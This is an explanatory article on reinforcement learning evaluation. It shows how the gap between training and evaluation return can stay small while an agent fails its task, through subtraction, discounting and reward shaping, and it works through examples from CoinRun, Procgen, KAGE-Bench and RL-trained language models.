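# Why a small gap in return can hide task failure in reinforcement learning

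## Return, discounting and the generalisation gap

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Researchers usually train an agent under one set of conditions and then want to know how well it will do under others, such as new game levels or different lighting. They commonly measure this by taking the agent's average return (the total reward it collects in one attempt) under the training conditions and subtracting its average return under the new ones. A small difference can look like good generalisation even when the agent fails its task under both sets of conditions or, less obviously, when it completes the task only in training.

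### Crossing a level

*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-dimensional platform game that is simple enough to introduce the vocabulary. A character starts at the left end of a level and has 500 time steps to run and jump to the right. One such attempt is an *episode*. At every step the game is in some *state*, which includes the character's position and speed and the shape of the ground ahead. The agent receives only an *observation*, not the state itself. In this game the observation is a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, which the agent uses to choose an *action* (left, right, jump, or some combination of these). The agent's *policy*, written π, is the rule that maps observations to actions. Here it is a neural network that assigns a probability to each action.

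The *success condition* is that the character gets at least 490 units from its starting point. A character that never stops running covers about 500 units in 500 steps, so an agent that wastes more than about ten steps fails, even if it otherwise plays rather well.

After each action the agent also receives a number, the *reward*. The game's designer decides what earns it, and this need not match the success condition. One design gives 1 for reaching the finish and 0 for anything else. Another adds a small amount for each new unit of ground covered and subtracts a small amount for each jump or each step spent standing still. The second is a *shaped reward*, which is given for intermediate steps as well as, or instead of, completion.

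The *return* is the sum of the rewards in one episode. Most training methods work with a variant, the *discounted return*, in which later rewards count for less. They multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1:

r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + … + γ^(T−1)·r_(T−1)

T is the number of steps in the episode. One reason to discount is to keep the sum finite when an episode has no fixed end. With γ = 0.999, the value Cherepanov and colleagues use, a reward at the end of a 500-step episode counts about 61% as much as the same reward at the start. "Return" without "discounted" means the plain sum, with γ = 1.

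A single episode is weak evidence about an agent, since the level, the starting point and the agent's own choices may all involve chance. Researchers therefore average over many episodes and many settings. Let ξ stand for one full list of settings (which level, which background, which lighting) and D for a distribution over such lists, for instance "any of these 500 levels, with equal chance". The expected performance of a policy under D is then

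J(π; D) = E_(ξ∼D) E[ Σ_(t=0)^(T−1) γ^t · r(s_t, a_t) ]

where s_t and a_t are the state and the action at step t. Read it from the inside out: add up the discounted rewards of an episode, average over everything random in play under one list of settings, and then average over the lists. The *return gap* is the difference between two such averages:

Δ(π) = J(π; D_train) − J(π; D_eval)

A positive Δ means the agent earns less under the evaluation conditions than under the training ones. A Δ of zero means it earns the same under both, whatever that amount is.

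### Why researchers subtract

Researchers in supervised learning, which fits predictors to labelled examples, have long kept training data and test data apart. Reinforcement learning researchers mostly trained and scored agents on the same game, a practice that OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* likens to testing on the training set. An agent that had memorised a long sequence of moves could score as well as one that had learnt to play.

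*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the platform game CoinRun as an attempt at a remedy. Software generates each level from a seed number, so agents can train on some levels and be tested on others from the same source. The character starts at the far left and a coin lies at the far right. The episode ends when the character takes the coin, dies by hitting an obstacle, or uses up 1,000 steps. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one more on an unlimited supply, and averaged each agent's score over 10,000 episodes. With 500 training levels, their basic network scored 97.85 on the levels it had trained on and 70.54 on new ones. With 16,000, it scored 89.24 and 87.58. They measured overfitting as the difference between the two scores, which was 27 points with 500 levels and under 2 with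 16,000.

The gap in return works well as a measure in CoinRun because the coin is the only reward and its value never changes. The average return is therefore proportional to the completion rate, and a gap in return reflects a gap in completion. Even in CoinRun, though, a narrower gap can partly reflect worse training performance. As the number of training levels increased from 100 to 8,000, the basic network's test score rose by about 17 points and its training score fell by more than 10, and both changes narrowed the gap.

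The same paper has a second game, CoinRun-Platforms, in which agents with the same average return can complete very different numbers of levels. Several coins are scattered about each level. Each is worth 1, and collecting them all earns a further 9. A near-optimal agent averages about 20 per level, which suggests there are about eleven coins. With eleven coins, an agent that always collects ten would average 10 without completing any levels, the same average as an agent that completes half its levels and collects nothing on the rest. Cobbe and colleagues report that agents trained on 1,600 levels averaged 10.36 on those levels and 8.91 on new ones. The gap of 1.45 is small, and the two averages alone are not enough to determine how many levels the agents completed in either condition.

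Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, then extended the method to Procgen, a suite of 16 generated games, and recommended training on 500 levels and testing on unseen ones. They also showed why a training score is not enough. Agents trained on one fixed sequence of levels became competent at the first several, but when tested on randomly chosen sequences, they turned out to have learnt almost nothing about the game's levels in general.

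Procgen's generalisation results are mean returns, and its games differ in what earns reward. In Maze, the agent earns reward only by reaching the cheese. In Miner, it earns a little for each diamond and more for finishing the level, and in FruitBot it loses reward for collecting the wrong objects. Return matched completion in CoinRun, which made the gap in return easy to interpret. That match did not hold across Procgen, but researchers kept measuring generalisation by subtracting test return from training return. Cobbe and colleagues noted part of the problem from the start, remarking that in some games the gap is small "only because both training and test performance are poor".

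The measure still became popular. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a NeurIPS competition that evaluated submissions on the 16 games and four new ones. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, calls the return gap "the field's headline transfer metric" and complains that papers almost always report it without a reference point, such as the return of an agent that acts at random.

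There is a reasonable case for reporting the generalisation gap alongside the test score. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adapts the gap from supervised learning, where it is test loss minus training loss. For reinforcement learning it becomes training return minus test return, because agents maximise reward while predictors minimise loss. Kirk and colleagues point out that benchmark games look very little like the tasks for which people eventually want agents, so a high score on a particular game is of limited interest in itself. How far performance drops when conditions change may carry over better. If algorithm A has a higher test score than algorithm B but a much larger gap, someone with a new application might sensibly prefer B, whose behaviour after deployment should stay closer to what they saw in training. Kirk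 and colleagues still want the gap to supplement test performance, not replace it.

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) reject the framework altogether in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that a split between training and test sets is misleading in reinforcement learning because an agent's policy determines what experience it gathers.

### What a small gap leaves open

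In Procgen, new levels differ from old ones in both layout and appearance, so a drop in return may mean that the agent failed to recognise something or that the level was harder. KAGE-Bench, by Cherepanov and colleagues, removes this ambiguity by changing only the game's appearance (a *visual shift*) and keeping its dynamics and rewards fixed.

Suppose the character stands in front of a rise in the ground. Against a black background the network might give jumping a probability of 90%, and against a purple one 20%. The rise is the same and a jump would have the same effect. For any state, one can average the network's action probabilities over all the images that the game might draw of that state:

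π_ξ(a | s) = ∫ π(a | o) O_ξ(do | s)

Here O_ξ is the distribution of images o under the visual settings ξ, and π_ξ is a policy defined on states. Cherepanov and colleagues prove that an agent playing from images under ξ produces the same distribution of states and actions as π_ξ does in the underlying game, provided the agent has no memory and reacts only to the current image. For such agents, the return gap under a visual shift is exactly the difference in return between two policies in that game.

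Cherepanov and colleagues argue that the gap in return is not enough, even when the comparison is this clean. Return combines shaped rewards, penalties and the effects of inefficient exploration, so it "may obscure whether an agent nearly solves the task or fails catastrophically". They add that when a policy fails in both the training and evaluation settings, the gap can be small even though the agent cannot do the task at all. Their objection to return goes further than the remark about poor Procgen scores. A reader who looked at both returns would at least notice that they were low, but if return is a poor guide to task completion, seeing both does not help much.

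Counting completions can reveal task failures that average return hides. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) wanted "a metric independent of reward shaping", so alongside average reward they reported the share of episodes in which the agent met a stated goal, such as walking 20 metres. But a success rate treats every failure alike, so for the platform game it helps to separate four outcomes. The table gives an invented episode for each, with its return under two simple reward schemes. *Progress* is the distance travelled divided by the 490 units that success requires.

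| Outcome | Distance | Progress | Return if the only reward is 1 for success | Return if each new unit of ground earns 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 495 | 1.01 | 1 | 99 |
| Near miss | 480 | 0.98 | 0 | 96 |
| Partial progress | 245 | 0.50 | 0 | 49 |
| Outright failure | 10 | 0.02 | 0 | 2 |

The line between a near miss and partial progress is a matter of judgement, but the extremes are clear. An agent that stops ten units short probably has a problem with timing, while one that stops after ten units may not have recognised its own character on the screen. The first reward scheme gives both agents the same return. The second gives them very different returns, but it separates a near miss from a completed level by only 3 points out of 99, so an agent that went from always succeeding to always just missing would show a return gap of 3.

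Averaging returns across episodes hides further detail. Under the second scheme, a mean return of about 50 could come from an agent that stops making progress halfway through every episode, or from one that finishes half of its episodes and barely leaves the start in the others.

Three separate mechanisms can make the return gap small while the agent is failing:

- Subtraction cancels shared failure, so an agent that does equally badly in both conditions has a gap of zero.
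- Discounting shrinks late rewards, and a reward for completion usually comes late, so losing it may hardly change the discounted return.
- Shaped rewards and penalties can swamp completion, when what the agent earns or loses along the way is much larger than anything that depends on finishing.

Each of these three effects can occur without the other two. Subtraction would cancel failure shared by both conditions even if researchers recorded success rates instead of reward. Discounting shrinks the reward for finishing even in a game like CoinRun, which has no other reward and no penalties. Shaped rewards can outweigh the reward for completion even without discounting (γ = 1) and within a single condition. Fixing one effect therefore leaves the others in place. For example, a researcher who reports undiscounted returns will still find a gap of zero for an agent that never leaves the start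 of the level in either condition.

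## How subtraction hides failure in both conditions

An agent that finishes every level in both conditions has a return gap of zero, and so does an agent that never leaves the start in either. Splitting each average return into the part from successful episodes and the part from failed ones helps show when a small gap is informative.

### Splitting the gap into three terms

Let p be the success rate in training and q the success rate in evaluation. Let S_train and F_train be the mean returns of successful and failed training episodes, and S_eval and F_eval the same for evaluation. The average returns are then weighted means:

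J_train = p·S_train + (1 − p)·F_train

J_eval = q·S_eval + (1 − q)·F_eval

Now take a hypothetical agent that succeeds at the evaluation rate q, but whose episodes still earn what they earned in training. Its average return would be q·S_train + (1 − q)·F_train. Adding this quantity to J_train − J_eval and then subtracting it again changes nothing, but it lets one regroup the terms:

Δ = (p − q)(S_train − F_train) + q(S_train − S_eval) + (1 − q)(F_train − F_eval)

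The first term is the fall in the success rate multiplied by the extra return from a success. The second is the change in return from successful episodes, and the third is the change in return from failed ones. If the agent never succeeds in one of the conditions, S is undefined for that condition, but we can give it any value because it cancels out.

Suppose a successful episode earns 10, a failed one earns 2, and the agent's success rate falls from 90% to 50%. The gap is 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, as in the top row of the table. The other rows, also invented, have gaps at or near zero.

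| Case | p | q | S_train | F_train | S_eval | F_eval | J_train | J_eval | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible drop | 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 9.2 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| Success in both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 0 |
| Failure in both | 0 | 0 | – | 2 | – | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Success barely pays | 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 | 9.8 | 10 | 9.8 | 9.98 | 9.90 | 0.08 |
| Terms cancel | 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 8.4 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 0 |

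When p = q and each kind of episode earns the same return in both conditions, all three terms are zero, whether the shared success rate is 90% or 0%.

The gap also shrinks when S is close to F. If a success earns only 0.2 more than a failure, a fall of 40 percentage points in the success rate lowers the average return by 0.08. Discounting and shaped rewards can each bring S this close to F, as the next two sections explain.

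The terms cancel in the last row. The lower success rate lowers the average return by 3.2, but failed episodes now return 8.4 instead of 2, which raises the average by 0.5 × 6.4 = 3.2. This could happen in a game that rewards distance covered, if the agent's rare failures in training are early falls into a pit and its failures in evaluation end just short of the goal.

Reporting both returns alongside the gap would reveal the agent that averages 2 in both conditions. But it would not distinguish the agent that succeeds 90% of the time in both conditions from the agent whose success rate falls to 50%, because each has a return of 9.2 in both conditions. Telling those two apart requires a count of completions.

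The formula can also produce a large gap when the agent has lost no ability to do the task. If the agent never succeeds in either condition, Δ = F_train − F_eval, which can be large if failure gives a lower return in one condition than in the other.

### Paying only for success

A reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else, with no discounting, removes two of these problems. S is always 1 and F is always 0, so they are as far apart as the reward allows and don't change between conditions. The average return then equals the success rate, and the return gap is p − q.

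Researchers often train language models this way. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a set-up in which each action adds one token (a word or part of a word) to the text. When the model finishes, a program called a verifier gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The undiscounted return is therefore the probability of a correct answer, and its average over a set of problems is the model's accuracy on the first attempt.

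This change does not help when the model fails in both conditions. A model that goes from 95% on training problems to 94% on new ones has a gap of one percentage point, and so does a model that goes from 2% to 1%. Since q cannot be negative, the gap p − q can never exceed p. A model that solves 3% of its training problems therefore cannot have a gap above 3 points, however badly it does on new ones.

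### Test performance first

Kirk and colleagues say in their survey that a policy that acts at random will probably have a gap of about zero. They add that the size of the gap may mean little if rewards are not comparable between training and testing, and that an agent that generalises poorly can also have a gap of zero if the test levels happen to be easier. They recommend comparing algorithms mainly by test performance, in benchmarks built around specific difficulties such as visual distraction or sparse reward. The gap can then break ties between algorithms with very similar test scores, and it also indicates how predictable an agent will be after deployment.

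Kirk and colleagues also defend some methods that narrow the gap only by lowering the training return. Such a method doesn't improve test performance by itself, but combining it with another method that raises training performance could. This is a reasonable hope, though they acknowledge that it depends on the two methods not interfering with each other.

An experiment by Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning*, illustrates the risk of aiming at the gap directly. They start from a known upper bound:

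Δ(π) ≤ √( (2D² / |L|) × MI )

D is a bound on the range of possible returns and |L| is the number of training levels. MI is the mutual information between the policy and the identity of the level, roughly how much the agent's processing reveals about which level it is on. An agent that has memorised a separate solution for each level has a high MI. A low MI means the agent treats levels alike, which may be because it has learnt a general skill or because it has learnt nothing.

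Garcin and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games and compared several rules for choosing which level to practise next. The rule that directly minimised mutual information narrowed the gap most, but the harm to training performance outweighed the benefit. Another rule, which favoured levels where the agent predicted its own future reward poorly, narrowed the gap less and slightly improved training performance. Anyone ranking the rules by gap alone would have picked the wrong one. Garcin and colleagues note that destroying all the information in the training data would guarantee a gap of zero, with equally bad performance on both sets of levels.

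### Ratios and decibels

One possible repair is to divide the two returns instead of subtracting them. Aleksandrowicz and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2024), in *Metrics for Assessing Generalization of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Environments*, propose a ratio and a version of it in decibels:

G_ratio = J_eval / J_train

G_dB = 10·log₁₀(G_ratio)

The ratio is 0.5, or about −3 decibels, for the model that falls from 2% to 1%, and 0.99, or about −0.05 decibels, for the one that falls from 95% to 94%. Division therefore separates two drops that are equal under subtraction. It also makes requirements easy to state, such as that an agent must keep at least 95% of its training return. The decibel scale contains the same information as the ratio but spreads out severe losses. An agent that keeps a tenth of its return scores −10, and one that keeps a hundredth scores −20.

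Neither version helps when the agent fails equally in both conditions. A model that solves 2% of the problems in both training and evaluation has a ratio of 1, the same as a model that solves 95% in both. If the model solves no problems in either condition, the ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. This is arguably better than a gap of zero, because an undefined result prompts someone to investigate.

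Ratios also create a problem when returns are negative. An agent whose return falls from −50 to −100 has a ratio of 2, as though its performance had doubled. Aleksandrowicz and Jaworek-Korjakowska therefore require researchers to shift returns into a positive range first, but the ratio then depends on the size of the shift. Returns of 2 and 1 have a ratio of 0.5, but adding 100 to each changes the ratio to 0.99.

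They tried the measures on simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and varied one physical property of each task from 10% to 200% of its training value. They discarded 18 of the 28 tasks because the agents had found no solution or their returns were too uncertain. Even in the remaining ten, one algorithm's returns on the walking tasks rose as the simulated hips became stronger, which they attributed to poor training. They warn that "it is easier to generalize failure than success" and that relative measures do not show how well the agent did originally.

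### Measuring the random floor

Subtracting or dividing two returns gives no reference point for judging how good a return of 2 or 9 is. Cobbe and colleagues supplied one for Procgen by rescaling each return R to (R − R_min)/(R_max − R_min), where R_min and R_max are rough lower and upper limits for the game. This makes a single score much easier to interpret but doesn't help with the gap, because subtracting one rescaled return from another cancels R_min and leaves the original gap divided by a constant.

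Keshari proposes instead measuring a random floor, which is the return of an agent that picks its actions uniformly at random. The random agent plays the same training levels and held-out levels (those the trained agent never trained on) as the trained agent, under the same evaluation code, and the measurement takes minutes.

Keshari trained agents on eight Procgen games with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Each agent trained on 200 levels for 8 million steps. Each game had six agents, with three random seeds for each of two network designs. Keshari evaluated every agent over 384 episodes on the training levels and 384 on 100 held-out levels. The random agent's gap ranged from −0.34 in CoinRun to +0.39 in Heist, and sampling error could account for either. Kirk and colleagues expected a random policy to have a near-zero gap like this.

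The table gives results for four of the games. "Sampled" and "greedy" are two ways of choosing actions from the same trained network.

| Game and action rule | Training return | Held-out return | Gap | Random floor, training | Random floor, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot, sampled | 18.12 | 18.35 | −0.23 | 1.40 | 1.67 |
| CoinRun, sampled | 5.74 | 5.72 | +0.02 | 2.94 | 3.28 |
| Heist, sampled | 4.42 | 2.88 | +1.54 | 3.54 | 3.15 |
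| Heist, greedy | 1.16 | 0.45 | +0.71 | 3.54 | 3.15 |
| Miner, sampled | 7.48 | 5.93 | +1.55 | 1.24 | 1.17 |
| Miner, greedy | 1.21 | 0.60 | +0.61 | 1.24 | 1.17 |

StarPilot and CoinRun both have gaps that are statistically indistinguishable from zero. In StarPilot, a shooting game, the agents earn eleven times what a random agent earns on held-out levels, so here the gap is small and the agents can play the game. In CoinRun, they earn less than twice what a random agent earns. The coin is worth 10 in this version of the game, so these returns mean that the agents reach it on about 57% of held-out levels and a random agent reaches it on about 33%.

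Even that comparison overstates how well the CoinRun agents did. Cobbe and colleagues took their R_min from agents trained with the screen blanked out, and for CoinRun it is 5. Keshari's agents earned 5.72, only slightly more than agents that could not see the level. It would not be surprising if agents that make so little use of the screen did equally well on old and new levels.

StarPilot also shows that the gap can widen while an agent improves. After 25 million steps, the held-out return had risen from 18.35 to 27.87 and the gap from −0.23 to +2.11. The longer runs also used more parallel copies of the game, so training time may not be the only cause. Judged by the gap alone, the agents from the shorter runs would still look better, even though they score a third less on new levels.

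### Sampled and greedy actions

A trained policy gives each of Procgen's 15 actions a probability. An evaluator can sample an action according to those probabilities or always take the most probable one, which is called the greedy rule. The choice matters little if the policy is nearly certain in every state, but otherwise the two methods can make the same network behave very differently.

In Miner, a digging game, agents with the same weights earned 5.93 on held-out levels when they sampled actions and 0.60 when they chose greedily. The floor was 1.17, and all six agents were above it when sampling and below it when greedy. Yet the greedy gap was 0.61, less than half the sampled gap.

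Heist shows failure in both conditions more clearly. The agent has to collect keys and open locks to reach a gem, and a level gives a reward of either 10 or 0, so returns convert directly into completion rates. Greedy agents completed about 12% of training levels and 5% of held-out ones, compared with 35% and 32% for random play. The greedy gap of 0.71 is therefore between two returns far below chance. Sampling actions more than doubled the gap, even though it raised the held-out completion rate to about 29%, which is not distinguishable from random play.

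With 25 million steps of training, the sampled Heist agents' training return rose to 6.94, about twice the floor, but their held-out return was 3.00, still at chance. The gap grew to 3.94 because the agents got better at the training levels. Neither they nor the agents trained for 8 million steps show any detectable skill on new levels, yet by the usual reading of the gap, the agents trained for longer generalise much worse.

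Keshari suggests that a trained agent can do worse than random because a greedy agent commits to whichever action is narrowly ahead, even when the lead is arbitrary. If it walks into a wall and the picture does not change, it will walk into the wall again, while an agent that samples will eventually do something else. The greedy rule may also choose a move the policy does not favour overall, because it compares actions individually even when several have the same effect. In Miner, three of the 15 actions move the character left. If a policy gave each of them 15% and gave "up" 20%, the greedy rule would choose up, although sampling from the policy would move the character left 45% of the time.

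Keshari tested this second explanation by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing. This changed the chosen action on 38% of held-out steps in Miner and 73% in Heist, but returns stayed below the floor in both games. That result makes arbitrary commitment the more likely explanation but doesn't prove it. Greedy play can also earn more than sampling, as it did on held-out levels in FruitBot, where it returned 25.79 compared with 22.89 for sampling.

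Published Procgen gaps are not necessarily wrong. Keshari checked the code of twelve earlier projects, eleven of which tested agents on held-out levels. All eleven used sampling for this type of agent and measured training and test returns in matching ways. But nine of them did not explicitly set the action rule where the evaluation takes place, so the behaviour they measured depended on a default.

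The study has several limits, most of which Keshari acknowledges. A random floor is an easy standard to beat. In Dodgeball the agents scored 1.09, significantly above the random floor of 0.47 but below the 1.5 that Cobbe and colleagues use as R_min. The agents were also weak in general. They averaged 0.19 on held-out levels on the Cobbe scale, where 0 is roughly a blind agent and 1 is close to the maximum. Better agents would probably be more certain of their actions, so the choice of action rule might matter less. Six agents per game were too few to settle the results for two of the games, and the study covers only half of Procgen and a single algorithm. Keshari also wrote the analysis plan after seeing some initial results. The Heist result has some outside support, because the held-out curve that Cobbe and colleagues published for that game ends near 2, which is also close to chance.

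Comparing the agent's return with that of random play on both sets of levels would reveal most cases of shared failure, including the KAGE-Bench runs that Cherepanov and colleagues say had small gaps because the agent failed in both conditions. This comparison would miss an agent that scores well above random play but never finishes the task.

### Small gaps in language models

Small differences between training and test scores are now common in language models trained by reinforcement learning. *GrammarRL* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to help models produce text that fits a formal grammar, tracks a model with about a billion parameters on training and test examples. The two curves stay close throughout, and *GrammarRL* takes this as a sign of limited overfitting. This is an ordinary generalisation gap, and it can be small whether the scores are high or low.

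Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, report a different kind of vanishing gap, which is easy to confuse with this one. They train one copy of a model on a benchmark's training problems and another, the "oracle", on its test problems. They then evaluate both copies on the test problems. The *Oracle Performance Gap* measures how much a model gains from training on the test problems. It is the oracle's accuracy minus the other copy's accuracy, divided by the oracle's accuracy.

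With reinforcement learning, the gap was almost zero, between −0.77% and 1.07% across four benchmarks (three of mathematics and one of medical exam questions) and two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. Chen and colleagues found similarly small gaps with another model family, another training algorithm and other kinds of reasoning problems. With supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written answers, the gap on the same four benchmarks was between about 5% and 36%.

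These models were not failing, since their accuracies ranged from about 35% to 92%. But subtraction can also hide a shared lack of improvement, which shows up only when the scores are compared with the untrained model's, just as shared failure shows up in a comparison with a random policy. The smaller Qwen model scored 62.20% on the MATH benchmark before training and 64.62% after, whether it was trained on the training problems or the test problems. The gap is zero, but each copy improved by only 2.4 points, so there was little improvement for them to differ in. The medical questions are better evidence. There the larger model rose from 52.24% to 75.20% with the training problems and to 75.60% with the test problems, so nearly all of a large improvement carried over to questions it had not seen.

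Chen and colleagues conclude that being unseen is no longer enough to make a test problem a good test of generalisation, and that the benchmarks probably contain a lot of redundancy between their training and test halves. The redundancy is plausible, but the training method must matter too, because the same benchmarks produced large gaps under supervised fine-tuning. With a verifier, the model learns only whether its answer was right, which gives it far less to memorise than a written answer does. A near-zero oracle gap may therefore reflect how little the model memorises under reinforcement learning as much as the quality of the benchmark.

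They then looked for weaknesses that the standard split does not reveal. In one experiment they sorted mathematics problems into five levels of difficulty and trained a separate copy of the larger model on each. Averaged over all five levels, the copies scored between 78.6% and 80.1%. On the hardest problems, the copy trained on the easiest level scored 52% and the copy trained on the hardest level scored 64%, but the second copy had practised on those problems. In a related experiment with new problems, the difference on the hardest level was only 2.5 points for the larger model but 15 for the smaller one.

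Another experiment trained models on a cluster of similar problems and tested them on problems increasingly unlike those. The larger model gained 7.25 points over its untrained version on the most similar problems and lost 2.5 points on the least similar. Each group had only 80 problems, so the loss amounts to about two problems.

Accuracy dropped most when Chen and colleagues rewrote problems to include a false rule and asked the model to follow it. The larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on the rewritten ones. One problem included the rule that addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division, but the model still used the usual order.

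## How discounting shrinks late success

Discounting can bring the generalisation gap in return close to zero even when an agent completes every training episode and no evaluation episodes. This can happen if the agent finishes the training episodes late, because a late success has almost the same discounted return as a failure.

### A reward for finishing

In a task that gives a reward of 1 on completion and 0 otherwise, an agent that finishes at step τ has a discounted return of γ^τ. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, finishing at step 400 gives a return of 0.99^400, or about 0.018. If the agent always finishes at step 400 in training and never finishes in evaluation, the gap between its training and evaluation returns is about 0.018, out of a maximum of 1.

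A second agent finishes at step 10 in training and at step 60 in evaluation. It always succeeds, but its gap is 0.904 − 0.547 = 0.357, about twenty times as large as the first agent's. Ranking the two agents by return gap would therefore favor the one that fails every evaluation episode. Because the reward is given only for success, a near miss scores 0, the same as an outright failure.

Most agents succeed only some of the time. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, work out what discounting does to a success-only reward in that case. If p is the success rate and no episode lasts longer than H steps, they prove that

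γ^H · p ≤ expected discounted return ≤ p

With γ = 0.99 and H = 500, γ^H is about 0.0066. A return of 0.0066 could therefore come from an agent that always succeeds on the last step, or from one that succeeds immediately in 0.66% of its episodes and fails in the rest.

The effect is milder if every episode runs for exactly H steps and gives its reward at the end. Discounting then multiplies every agent's success rate by the same γ^H, so the ranking of agents doesn't change. The return gap becomes γ^H(p − q), where q is the success rate in evaluation. This gap is tiny, but the ratio of the two returns still equals the ratio of the success rates.

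Many tasks end as soon as the agent succeeds, so the discounted return depends on both how often and how quickly it succeeds. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of training episodes, always at step 100, and in 50% of evaluation episodes, always at step 42. Its returns are 0.9 × 0.366 = 0.329 and 0.5 × 0.656 = 0.328, so the gap is about 0.002. This could happen if levels vary in length and the agent completes only the short ones during evaluation.

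*ProCredit* (2026) isolates the effect of speed by comparing attempts at the same task in groups where every attempt succeeded. The agents were built on models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. With γ = 0.95, longer attempts received less return. *ProCredit* discounts the credit for individual turns but not the score for a whole attempt.

### A cost for every step

Designers often encourage speed by charging the agent 1 for every step until it finishes. An agent that finishes after n steps then has a discounted return of

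−(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(n−1)) = −(1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ)

With a reward of −1 per step, γ = 0.99 and a limit of 1,000 steps, an agent that finishes after 500 steps gets a return of about −99.34, and one that never finishes gets about −100.00. If an agent finishes after 500 steps in training but never finishes in evaluation, the gap between its returns is 0.65. Without discounting, the returns would be −500 and −1,000, a gap of 500.

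The two episodes receive the same rewards for the first 500 steps, which account for nearly all of the discounted total. The 500 extra steps in the failed episode lower the return by only 0.65. The return is much more sensitive to early completion, since finishing after 50 steps would give −39.50. An agent that is one step from the goal when time runs out gets the same −100.00 as an agent that never moved.

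### A limit on what late behaviour can change

Both examples follow from a general bound. Suppose two episodes earn the same rewards before step t and may differ in any way afterwards. If every reward lies between r_min and r_max, the rewards at a later step k can differ by at most r_max − r_min, and discounting multiplies that difference by γ^k. Adding up the largest possible differences gives

(γ^t + γ^(t+1) + γ^(t+2) + …)(r_max − r_min) = γ^t (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

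Averaging over episodes does not change the limit. If an agent behaves the same in both conditions until step t, its return gap cannot exceed that limit, whatever goes wrong later.

In the step-cost example, rewards are −1 or 0 and the episodes diverge at step 500, so the bound is 0.0066/0.01 = 0.66. The actual gap is 0.65, slightly less because the episode stops at 1,000 steps. The bound is far too loose for the completion reward. At step 400 it is 1.80, because it allows for a reward difference of 1 at every later step. The agent receives the completion reward only once, so a failure after step 400 can lower the return by at most 0.018.

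Researchers use bounds of this kind to simplify their calculations. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) replaces an endless task with a finite one because the discarded rewards can add only a small, known amount. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same argument to decide how long to keep a simulation running to estimate the discounted return accurately. With γ = 0.99 and rewards no larger than 1, its formula gives 917 extra steps for an error of at most 0.01. Ignoring the distant future is harmless when estimating the discounted return, but it is a problem when checking whether the agent finishes.

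The *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), roughly measures how far ahead rewards still affect the discounted return. It equals the sum of all the weights in an endless episode. With γ = 0.99 the weights sum to 100, the same as for 100 undiscounted steps. A reward at step 100 still has 37% of its full weight, so the horizon is not a sharp cut-off. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly as the number of steps needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the total weight. For geometric discounting this is log_γ ε, rounded up. With γ = 0.99, it takes 459 steps to cover 99% of the weight.

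With γ = 0.999, the effective horizon is 1,000 steps, twice the length of a 500-step episode. The table shows how the gaps in the earlier examples change.

| Training | Evaluation | Gap, γ = 0.99 | Gap, γ = 0.999 | Gap, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes at step 400, reward of 1 | Never finishes | 0.018 | 0.670 | 1 |
| Finishes at step 10, reward of 1 | Finishes at step 60 | 0.357 | 0.048 | 0 |
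| Finishes after 500 steps, cost of 1 per step | Never finishes in 1,000 steps | 0.65 | 238.7 | 500 |

At γ = 0.999, the agent that stops succeeding has a much larger gap in return than the agent that only slows down. The discounted return can still differ from the success rate, though. Adalat and colleagues show that γ must be at least (1 − ξ)^(1/H) to guarantee a difference of no more than ξ over H steps for every policy. To keep the difference within 0.01 over 500 steps, γ would have to be at least about 0.99998.

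### Training on one return and reporting another

Discounting shrinks late success in published results less often than the formulas suggest, because many researchers train agents on the discounted return but report the undiscounted one. *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (Tang, Rowland and colleagues, 2021) says that the undiscounted return is the objective of interest in most applications. It gives the example of simulated robot tasks, where γ is usually 0.99 and episodes last 1,000 steps. The effective horizon in training is then 100 steps, a tenth of the episode length used to evaluate the agent.

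A paper's definition of the return gap may not show whether the measured returns were discounted. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2019) defines the gap with discounted returns but remarks that γ = 1 is common "when quantifying actual performance". Cherepanov and colleagues also include γ in their definition, but their published returns appear to be undiscounted sums.

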